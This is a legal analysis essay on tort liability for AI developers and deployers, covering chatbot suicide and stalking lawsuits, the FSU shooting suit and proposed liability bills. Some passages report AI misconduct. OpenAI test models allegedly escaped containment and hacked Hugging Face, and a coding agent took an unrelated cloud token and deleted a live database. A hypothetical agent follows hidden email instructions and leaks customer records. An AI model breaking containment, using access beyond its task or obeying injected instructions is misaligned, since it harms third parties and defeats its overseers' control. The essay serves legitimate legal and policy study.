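| Ordinary value | High, as the courts stressed | High for aircraft, disputed for a weak door | Not a main reason |

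How specifically a company must foresee the harm may be the most important row, because a judge can change whether the harm counts as foreseeable by describing it more or less specifically. A fertiliser company can almost always foresee that someone will eventually make a bomb with its product, but almost never that a terrorist will use it to blow up a particular building. The fertiliser judges used something close to the specific description, while Hellerstein used one much closer to the general description.

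The last row can also mislead, because the relevant value is that of the feature a victim wants changed rather than the whole product. Fertiliser is valuable, but the Port Authority was asking only for an additive in it. Airliners are valuable too, but that didn't end the case against Boeing, where the feature at issue was a door that was easy to open.

### Analysis: hosted and downloadable models

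None of these cases involved AI, so how they apply to it is legally unsettled. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that locks a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because treatment is delayed. The model might be hosted on the developer's servers, or the criminal might have downloaded its weights and run it on a private machine.

Foreseeability is much the same for both. New Jersey's test depends on the industry's general experience, and METR's comparison of twelve companies' safety policies shows that planning for misuse is now common practice. A developer would struggle to call an attack remote if its competitors publish plans for preventing it. Section 449 further weakens the position of a developer whose own safety case describes the attacker. If the safeguards exist to stop people like this criminal, and the developer was careless with them, then the crime is the hazard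 that made the developer negligent.

Liability is harder to judge when the disaster is unprecedented. A developer sued over an engineered pandemic could argue, as the fertiliser makers did, that nothing like it had happened before. The victims could answer, as Hellerstein did, that each part of the danger was familiar. They seem to have the better argument if the developer had been testing its models for the ability to help create such a pandemic.

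Developers may respond by writing less down. This wouldn't protect them much, because liability also depends on what a company should have known, and other companies' published threat models would help to show that.

A hosted model's developer has the kind of control the airlines had. It can see what people ask, refuse to answer and close accounts. Russell excused ICI partly because it knew nothing about its customers' criminal tendencies, but a developer may learn of them from its logs. If its monitoring had flagged the hospital attacker three weeks earlier and nobody had acted, the developer would look less like ICI and more like an airline that let a passenger board after he set off the metal detector. Some pending lawsuits over crimes raise the question of how such a warning affects a developer's liability.

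The comparison with airlines has limits, because a metal detector gives a fairly clear signal, while a conversation about malware often doesn't show whether the user is attacking a hospital or defending one. The developer could also cite *Hamilton* and argue that a duty to everyone whom any user might harm has no boundary. Hellerstein responded to a similar objection from the airlines by pointing out that only people who had suffered physical injury or property damage were suing, which made them a large but limited group.

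Alteration is a weak defence for the developer of a hosted model, because a jailbreak changes what the user types, not the model. It is more like forcing a door than mixing chemicals. The developer might still argue that its model supplied only a raw material. That argument would be good if the criminal got one general fact from the model and did everything else alone, but poor if the model wrote the whole program and the criminal only had to run it.

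The alteration defence is much stronger when a model's weights are downloadable. A criminal can train the refusals out of the model, which closely resembles taking the guards off a machine. Under the New York decision that Roth cites, the manufacturer wins such a case no matter how foreseeable the change was. In New Jersey, by contrast, a manufacturer may be liable if it could have foreseen the change and prevented or reduced it.

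Victims could reply that the guards are the wrong comparison, because the dangerous ability was already in the weights when the developer released them. A model that can write malware doesn't need anything added to it, whereas the fertiliser needed another ingredient to explode. Victims could also propose filtering dangerous material out of the training data as a safer design, since this may be harder to undo than refusal training. Filtering would then be the nearest equivalent to the fertiliser additive, but proposing it would not guarantee success, since the additive was allegedly cheap and freely available and the Port Authority still lost.

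The developer of a downloadable model can't watch users or cut them off after release, and a similar lack of control helped the fertiliser makers. But those companies couldn't keep control of fertiliser once they sold it, whereas an AI developer can host its model instead of releasing it. A court could therefore find that the developer had control and gave it up by releasing the model. The developer would answer that researchers and businesses benefit from running and changing models themselves, and those benefits would count in its favour when a court weighed the alternatives.

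Under current law, the developer of a hosted model probably faces the greater risk of liability, especially if it had a warning about a particular user. This would be an uncomfortable result because it would reward companies for giving up the ability to prevent harm.

### Should the law be stricter with developers?

Mackenzie Arnold, head of strategy at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the law may be too lenient. In *AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) told US senators that courts might treat criminals' acts, or their changes to models, as intervening causes that relieve the developer of liability. Criminals who know they are breaking the law are hard to deter, and few could pay for a disaster. Arnold proposed strict liability for developers and some deployers when AI contributes to attacks on critical infrastructure or to harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

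Arnold also suggested that Congress consider strict liability for malicious use of stolen or openly released weights. Liability for stolen weights alone could encourage a company to publish its weights, because public weights can't be stolen. But Arnold called open-sourcing a major source of innovation, and suggested limiting the rule to the largest developers or letting companies apply for a safe harbour.

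Part of the case for leaving the law alone comes from Roth, who thought it "grossly unfair" to make the fertiliser companies anticipate and prevent terrorism, and left any expansion of their duties to the legislature. For AI, this argument is strongest for a small developer whose model gave a criminal minor help, and weakest for a large one that ignored its own warnings.

If Congress adopted Arnold's proposal, strict liability alone might not make developers liable for other people's attacks. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would normally still have to prove causation, and Russell applied the rule on supervening causes to product liability claims as well as to negligence. A statute meant to make developers liable would also need to say that a foreseeable crime doesn't break the chain of causation, which is the opposite of what Congress said about guns.

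## How are courts and legislatures applying these rules to AI?

Most rulings on AI so far have come early in a lawsuit, when a judge asks only whether a claim could succeed if the plaintiff's allegations were true. Much of what the public knows about these lawsuits comes from complaints, in which plaintiffs set out what they hope to prove.

### What judges have decided

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. She sued the company behind it in federal court in Florida. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that product liability law didn't apply because its chatbot was a service, and that the chatbot's output was speech users had a First Amendment right to receive.

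According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims because they concerned specific design features. A failure to check users' ages counts as a design issue in this sense, but the ideas a chatbot expresses do not.

The judge let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights. She was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but left that question open. In July 2025 she refused to let the company appeal at that stage.

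In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families before a jury heard her case. No appeals court reviewed the rulings, so other judges can disagree with them.

Courts might well disagree about whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because they have already disagreed about social media. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Facebook after finding it more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge in California asked whether each disputed feature was a product, rather than classifying whole platforms. Under that approach, a missing identity check in a shop's chatbot could be a product defect even if the conversation itself was a service. This distinction matters mainly for strict liability, since a victim can sue a careless service provider for negligence.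 The EU's new directive avoids the dispute by counting software as a product.

### Can a developer point to its terms of use?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They claim that GPT-4o, the model he used, was defectively designed because OpenAI built it to hold users' attention and make them emotionally dependent. They also allege that ChatGPT continued the conversations even though OpenAI's monitoring had flagged many of his messages. The remedies they seek include age checks and a feature that ends conversations about methods of self-harm.

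OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reports that the company told the court any cause lay in Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. OpenAI pointed out that under its terms of use, users must not ask for advice about self-harm or rely on the output as their only source of truth.

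These five kinds of use aren't equally strong legal defences. General Motors relied on unintended use in the car crash cases, and most courts have since rejected that defence. Unforeseeable use is a much better defence, but OpenAI's rules make it hard to prove here. A company that bans requests for advice about self-harm has evidently foreseen them, and if it also scans messages for signs of self-harm, it expects some people to break the ban.

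The terms might still count as a warning, and a jury could reduce the compensation because Raine chose to ignore them. But a term that few people read is a weak safeguard for a teenager in crisis, and California lets minors cancel most contracts. The clause about relying on the output seems irrelevant, because the family's main complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged their son, not that it gave him false information.

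OpenAI may have a stronger argument on causation. Raine's parents have to show that the product's design was a substantial cause of his death, not just that the design was bad. OpenAI said its response included difficult facts about Raine's mental health and life.

### The coordinated California cases

In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Coordination lets one judge deal with the questions the cases share, and doesn't mean any of the claims are true. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and worsened users' mental health. They blame its "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to agree with and flatter users, and say OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without enough testing.

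National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) listed four questions that were still open in May:

- Is ChatGPT a product? OpenAI's court filings call it a software-based service.
- Does Section 230 protect OpenAI? This 1996 law shields online services from lawsuits over content that other people provide. Plaintiffs answer that they are suing over OpenAI's own design choices.
- Does the First Amendment protect ChatGPT's answers?
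- Can the usual tests for a defective design work on a language model?

A developer could argue that a plaintiff can't identify the faulty part of a model or propose a better one, because nobody can point to the line of code that produced a given answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another.

This argument seems weak because the alternative design can be outside the model. A developer can add a classifier that recognises dangerous conversations and a rule that ends them. Experts can run the same conversations with and without this safeguard and compare the results, much as they crash-test a car with and without side rails. OpenAI could still reply that the safeguard would cut off too many harmless conversations, but the test results would help to settle that too.

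The coordination order decided nothing about foreseeability, so *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* goes too far in predicting that developers can no longer win by arguing that they couldn't have known about a risk. But the article is probably right that the plaintiffs will ask for internal safety evaluations, red-teaming records and any documents about known risks. A safety argument that OpenAI wrote to justify releasing a model could then become evidence of what it knew at the time of release.

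### Two lawsuits about harm to other people

In the Raine case, the person who died was the one who broke the rules. Two other suits from 2026 concern people hurt by someone else's use of ChatGPT, and they differ in how much OpenAI allegedly knew about that user.

The first is a stalking case in California, *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* quotes the complaint at length. Jane Doe, as the plaintiff calls herself, alleges that GPT-4o strengthened her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write clinical-looking reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. She sets out a series of warnings:

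1. In August 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the user for activity related to weapons that could cause mass casualties, and deactivated his account.
2. The next day, an employee reviewed the account, decided that the deactivation was a mistake and restored his access. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats that named people he was targeting.
3. On 13 November, Doe reported him to OpenAI by name as her stalker and asked for help. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, but did nothing.
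4. In January 2026, police arrested him. Prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

A court has yet to test these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI can hardly say that it knew nothing about this user.

The second suit follows a mass shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, in which a student killed two people and wounded several others. Vandana Joshi, a victim's widow, sued OpenAI and the gunman in federal court in May 2026. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT identified the gunman's weapons from photographs and explained how to use them. She argues that any thinking human who had read all his months of conversations would have realised he was planning an attack. She says OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to recognise the pattern and refer such conversations for human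 review.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has since argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December 2026. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

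### Why a warning changes the case

Both plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person you know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending your car to a drunk friend. The claim depends on what the defendant knew about a particular person, so it isn't enough to show that some users will do harm.

An invented example shows how much a warning can matter. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. The developer's monitoring catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent users. It would flag 90 planners and about 100,000 innocent users, so staff would have to review more than 1,100 accounts for each planner they found. They would read many private conversations and might still miss the signs. But if a victim writes in with her stalker's name, staff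 have only one account to read. In Learned Hand's formula, the warning raises the probability of harm and lowers the burden of preventing it.

People can also make false reports, for example to get a former partner's account closed, so a developer shouldn't ban everyone who is accused. It should review the account and record why it did or didn't act. Doe is seeking a similar order that would stop OpenAI from reversing a safety flag without a documented review.

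OpenAI's defence in the Florida State case is therefore reasonable but incomplete, because it leaves open why the company didn't know. A developer that chooses not to monitor for violent plans can always say it was unaware of them. The legal test includes what a company should have known, so Joshi can still win this point if she shows that ordinary monitoring would have picked out these conversations. Judging by the numbers in the example, she would probably need evidence of how accurate such monitoring was in early 2025, including how often it raised false alarms.

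A company that knows a user is dangerous doesn't always have a legal duty to protect the people that user threatens. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held in *Tarasoff v. Regents* that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens, because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. An AI company has a much looser relationship with its users, although it may have a more complete record of what they have said than a therapist would.

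| | Stalking suit | Florida State University suit |
|---|---|---|
| Warning from OpenAI's own system | A flag and a deactivation, allegedly | None alleged; Joshi says the system should have raised one |
| Warning from outside | The victim's own report, allegedly | None alleged |
| Could OpenAI have identified the victim? | Yes, by name | Probably not |
| Injury | Mainly fear and distress | Death |
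| Likely weak point | The kind of injury, and free speech | What OpenAI could have known |

As the table shows, Doe has the stronger evidence of warnings and Joshi has the more serious loss. A plaintiff with both would have a much better case than either of them. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the post on the stalking suit, is sceptical of most of Doe's claims. Courts usually require physical injury in product liability cases, and allow negligence claims for distress alone only in a narrow range of situations.

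Volokh also raises the First Amendment. American courts have repeatedly rejected negligence claims against the makers of films, songs and games that allegedly inspired violence, including one over a video game that a 14-year-old murderer played. Judges feared that publishers would censor themselves if juries could weigh the harms and benefits of what they published. Volokh thinks the same principles should apply to AI, mainly because users have an interest in what they can read and write with it. He adds that a defamation claim, which Doe did not make, might succeed because ChatGPT allegedly produced damaging falsehoods about her.

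The free speech objection is strong against Doe's request to ban psychological analyses of identifiable people, since a ban would restrict what every user could write, but it is weaker against her complaint about the restored account. A film studio doesn't know who is watching or receive warnings about particular viewers, whereas OpenAI allegedly knew the user's name and had been warned about that user. A court could require OpenAI to act on credible reports without restricting what ChatGPT may say to everyone else.

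### When the developer's own test fails

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested left an environment meant to be isolated and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The false assumption was about OpenAI's own test environment, not its customers.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. It called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", tightened its controls even though this would slow its research, and asked outside experts to investigate. Of the four senses of "responsible" that Porter and colleagues distinguish, OpenAI accepted two, that it had caused the harm and that it had a duty to prevent a repeat. It did not say that it was to blame or owed anyone money. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

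The first lawsuit came from an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports its allegation that roughly 700 AI agents took part in the hack. LASST argues that employees or officers caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. It doesn't claim that anyone at OpenAI ordered it. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports a related allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, which its founder hopes would push the whole industry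 to change how it develops AI.

OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). One obstacle for LASST is that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, not LASST itself. LASST says it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the incident, and it will have to persuade the court that this gives it the right to sue.

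The suit also relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. Under this law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Developers might otherwise have argued that the model's actions were a superseding cause, as a criminal's can be. But the law doesn't make the developer automatically liable. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly" to win under the computer crime law.

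State and federal officials took action too:

- **California.** The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for information as part of a formal investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta then sued on 16 November.
- **Florida.** The attorney general was already suing OpenAI under consumer protection law, and a federal judge had sent that case back to a state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. On 28 September he asked the court to halt the development of new OpenAI models, according to Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. His request cites several hacking incidents, some of which happened without OpenAI's knowledge, Sutton (2026) reports in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*.
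- **The federal government.** The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers for possible harm to consumers, according to 정 (2026), in *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건*, a Korean summary of reporting by the New York Times.

California's suit goes furthest. Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public as a whole. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A nuisance claim lets the state act against a danger to the public without waiting for individual victims to prove their losses.

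Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give his office full details, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with him, that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since July.

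OpenAI's point about other developers is a fair complaint about who gets sued, but it could hurt the company in court. If every major developer has seen its models misbehave in tests, OpenAI will find it hard to call the danger unforeseeable.

### Was the escape foreseeable?

OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", while California calls it "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. These descriptions could both be true, because models had already escaped from test environments, even if none had broken into another company in quite this way. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, report that OpenAI had disclosed other escapes by one of the same models days earlier, and that Anthropic had reported one by its model Mythos. OpenAI did not say when the escapes it disclosed had happened. If they came before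 the July test and the company knew about them, it was relying on an assumption that had already failed.

The cockpit door and fertiliser cases both depended on how specifically a company must foresee the harm. 정 reports that legal experts expect this question to be central for AI too, because negligence is hard to prove when a model does something its developer never expected.

An assumption about a test setting should nevertheless be harder to excuse than one about customers, for four reasons:

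- **Control.** The shop's chatbot has thousands of users whom its developer will never meet. OpenAI chose the computers, the network connections and the tasks in its test, and could have cut the connections or stopped the test.
- **Nobody else to blame.** There was no jailbreaker, careless shop or terrorist between OpenAI and the harm. OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and, in effect, the user.
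- **The purpose of the test.** OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The argument that the test was safe assumed that the models couldn't hack their way out, which was close to the question the test was supposed to answer.
- **The victim's position.** Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and could not have read any warning.

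OpenAI has a good answer on one point, which is that it could not have fixed the software flaw the models got out through, because nobody had known about it. But a company can expect unknown flaws, especially while it is testing models for their ability to find them, and add a second barrier, such as an alarm that stops the test when a model tries to reach the internet.

Developers could also argue that lawsuits like these will discourage them from testing dangerous abilities, which would leave everyone less safe. Courts can reduce that risk by faulting developers for poor containment rather than for running the test.

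The free speech and Section 230 defences look much weaker here than in the chatbot cases, because breaking into a computer isn't ordinarily speech and the models weren't passing on somebody else's content. 정 notes that it is still unclear how existing rules apply when an AI acts on outside systems instead of just producing text.

### Proposed laws

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 30 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, so plaintiffs would no longer have to argue that point, which the judge faced in Garcia. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the manufacturer. The sponsors say the threat of lawsuits would make companies design for safety instead of rushing to market, without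 stifling innovation.

Exactly a year later, a bipartisan group of senators was still pressing for such a law. They called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

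Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has proposed a state law with heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. The law's effect would depend largely on how it defined taking part. A chatbot that explains how a shotgun works gives the same answer to a hunter and a murderer, and a company that had to pay for every such answer might stop giving them to anyone. The proposal would be easier to defend if it covered only cases where the company had a warning or the conversation showed a plan to hurt someone.

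Opponents of new liability also argue that stricter rules could make companies withhold useful products, as the business groups supporting Tesla fear, and that small developers are less able than OpenAI to pay for lawyers and insurance. Another argument is that existing laws are enough. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that law enforcers could already hold companies and their chief executives accountable for dangerous, untested or defective products. She was calling for existing law to be enforced, but her statement also suggests that Congress could wait to see how the current cases turn out. The drawback of waiting is that cases can settle without answering the question, as Garcia's did.

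Some bills would instead protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would shield a developer from civil lawsuits over its AI's errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use the AI in their work, as long as the developer publishes certain documents about the model and doesn't act recklessly. The reasoning resembles the car industry's rule for parts. If a developer states a model's limits, a trained professional can judge whether to rely on the model and remains responsible for the result.

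An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would apply to much larger disasters. As introduced, it would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it wanted to avoid inconsistent state rules.

A liability shield could encourage companies to disclose more of their assumptions, but a published assumption can still be false. The Illinois bill would protect a developer that published its report but carelessly assumed that no skilled attacker would target its model, because carelessness falls short of recklessness. Legislators could keep most of the incentive to publish by protecting only developers that took reasonable care to check their published assumptions.

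None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

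## How should responsibility be divided among developer, deployer, user and regulator?

Anthropic has warned that liability for what autonomous agents do is an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports. When an AI system causes harm because a deployment assumption was false, lawyers and legislators offer four main answers about who should be responsible:

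- The developer answers for the environment in which people actually use its system.
- The developer answers only for harm within the conditions it disclosed.
- Responsibility follows control and knowledge.
- A public body sets the conditions and answers for setting them badly.

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells an AI agent that reads documents and does office work. Its safety argument assumes that every document comes from a trusted source, and the manual states this condition. An insurance broker connects the agent to its public email address to answer enquiries. A stranger, who is never found, sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the agent replies with the records of 2,000 customers, who lose a total of $500,000.

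### Who could have prevented the leak most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to act whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

Suppose the developer could spend $200,000 on a check that makes the agent ask a person before sending customer records to a new address. A firm could build the same check for itself for $15,000. If five firms connect the agent to public email, they can all protect themselves for $75,000, so the firms are the cheapest cost avoiders. If 100 firms do it, they would spend $1.5 million on the same protection, and the developer is. The answer changes at the fourteenth firm. (A firm that doesn't need the agent to read public email can avoid the danger for nothing by leaving it disconnected.)

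The theory can therefore support opposite conclusions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses it to argue that a securities firm with its own compliance team, rather than the company whose general-purpose model it uses, should usually be responsible for breaches of securities law. Arnold starts from a similar idea, that costs should fall on those most able to prevent harm, but worries that victims will sue small firms at the end of the supply chain when a large developer could have done more. Both could be right, because a brokerage knows more than a model developer about securities law but less about prompt injection.

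Holding only one party responsible can also be a mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economist Steven Shavell, points out that where several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that the rules leave without legal exposure will tend to invest too little in reducing it. The developer can train its model to resist hidden instructions, and the broker can limit which records the agent can open, but each precaution is still needed when the other is in place.

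### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability, which *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) summarises. The other three were treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and using terms of service to own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) updates all four for machine learning.

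Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an incident involving several parties. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small software company. When its credentials didn't work, the agent took a cloud access token from a file unrelated to its task and deleted the volume that held the live database. Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the agent, PocketOS assigned the work, and somebody had left a powerful token where the agent could read it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents, concludes that under current designs responsibility is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable.

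Someone can still be responsible when many parties are involved, though it is harder to find out who. The Nimrod review examined what each organisation's job had been and how it had done it, and criticised all three. By the same approach, the developer's job in the leak was to decide whether "trusted documents only" was a realistic condition for an office agent, and the broker's was to read the manual before connecting a public inbox.

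### Blame and compensation

The stranger who sent the email committed a crime, but that doesn't reduce anyone else's blame, because blame isn't a fixed quantity. If a guard leaves a bank vault open and two thieves empty it, each thief is fully to blame for the theft, and their guilt doesn't make the guard any less careless.

Jury verdicts can give the opposite impression because they divide damages using percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a jury puts 80% of the fault for the leak on the stranger, who can't pay, and 10% each on the developer and the broker. Under proportionate liability, each company pays only its own share, so the customers recover $100,000 of their $500,000. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $500,000 from either company, which can then try to recover part of it from the others. The jury's view of who did wrong is the same in both cases, but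 the loss from the stranger's failure to pay falls on different people. It seems fairer for a careless company to bear that loss than for its blameless victims to.

People find it hard to keep these questions apart. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of harm involving generative AI. At first participants could assign fault to the AI itself, and 36% did. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of all going to the company that deployed the AI.

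The participants were online volunteers who did not deliberate as a real jury would. Still, the result suggests that calling an agent "rogue" could cost victims money. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would help when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but less when it shifts to the victim, because the victim's own share of the blame is still deducted from the damages.

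The law could also compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue sketches a federal scheme, modeled on workers' compensation, that would pay fixed benefits for physical injuries and bar lawsuits over the injuries it covers. The broker's customers wouldn't qualify because they weren't physically hurt.

### Should the developer answer for the environment as it is?

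Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. The developer chooses to create the risk and profits from it, so it should pay when things go wrong. On this view, a developer is still liable if its safety argument assumed safer conditions than those it sells into. Public email is full of hostile messages, for example, so the developer of an office agent should have built it to handle them.

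The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Victims would not have to prove a defect or carelessness, which is hard when the developer holds the evidence. Deployers and users would be exempt, and a developer couldn't use a contract to make them cover its losses. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

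The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability for misuse covers far too much. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes a model that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. It also describes a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases. Making the original developer pay in either case seems wrong if the developer had no reason to expect harm.

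A developer also receives only part of the benefit its model creates. If it must pay for all the harm, it has reason to make the model refuse too much. For instance, a model could stop answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine because a few people might use the answers to hurt themselves. Weil responds that governments should subsidise beneficial AI. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's reason to block those answers.

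The Future of Life Institute's law would cover only catastrophes, which excludes most of these examples but also means it would not help the broker's customers. This answer therefore either applies too broadly to everyday harm or doesn't cover it.

### Can disclosed conditions limit what the developer answers for?

A ladder with a clear weight limit is useful, and people don't expect its maker to pay when someone overloads it. Similarly, an agent that is safe only with trusted documents could be useful to a firm that has only trusted documents, and could cost less than one built to withstand attacks. Developers might not sell such an agent if they were also responsible for every other use.

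The proposed RISE Act applies this reasoning to professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who would remain responsible for the advice they give, according to the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends the idea to users in general, who become responsible for safe use once they accept the terms, while the provider must answer only for serious bugs.

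*Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill, would protect developers from liability only if they meet certain conditions. A developer would have to publish its model's specification, and could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, with a written reason for each redaction. It would also have to update its documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new way for the system to fail. If it missed that deadline and the delay caused harm, it would lose its protection for that harm.

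But the broker's customers never saw the developer's conditions in the manual, so they had no chance to protect themselves. Under the RISE Act, a patient or client would lose the right to sue the developer even over errors whose harm a reasonable developer could have foreseen, because the bill's definition of an error includes them. A patient's compensation would then depend on whether the doctor could pay.

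Some users may not be bound by what they were told. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

The Illinois bill SB 3444 would have offered much broader protection, covering even catastrophes, to developers that published safety plans. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plans. Developers would not have had to show that their plans were any good.

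### Should responsibility follow control and knowledge?

A court could ask what each party controlled and knew, rather than choosing one responsible party in advance. The developer decides how its agent treats instructions inside a document, and the broker decides which inbox and records the agent can reach. Either might know something the other doesn't.

Supporters of this answer have quite different ideas about who is in control. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant with experience deploying AI holds the deployer mainly responsible for data leaks. The deployer chooses the model and the contract terms, and only the deployer deals directly with the people whose data is at risk. Arnold instead emphasises what developers control.

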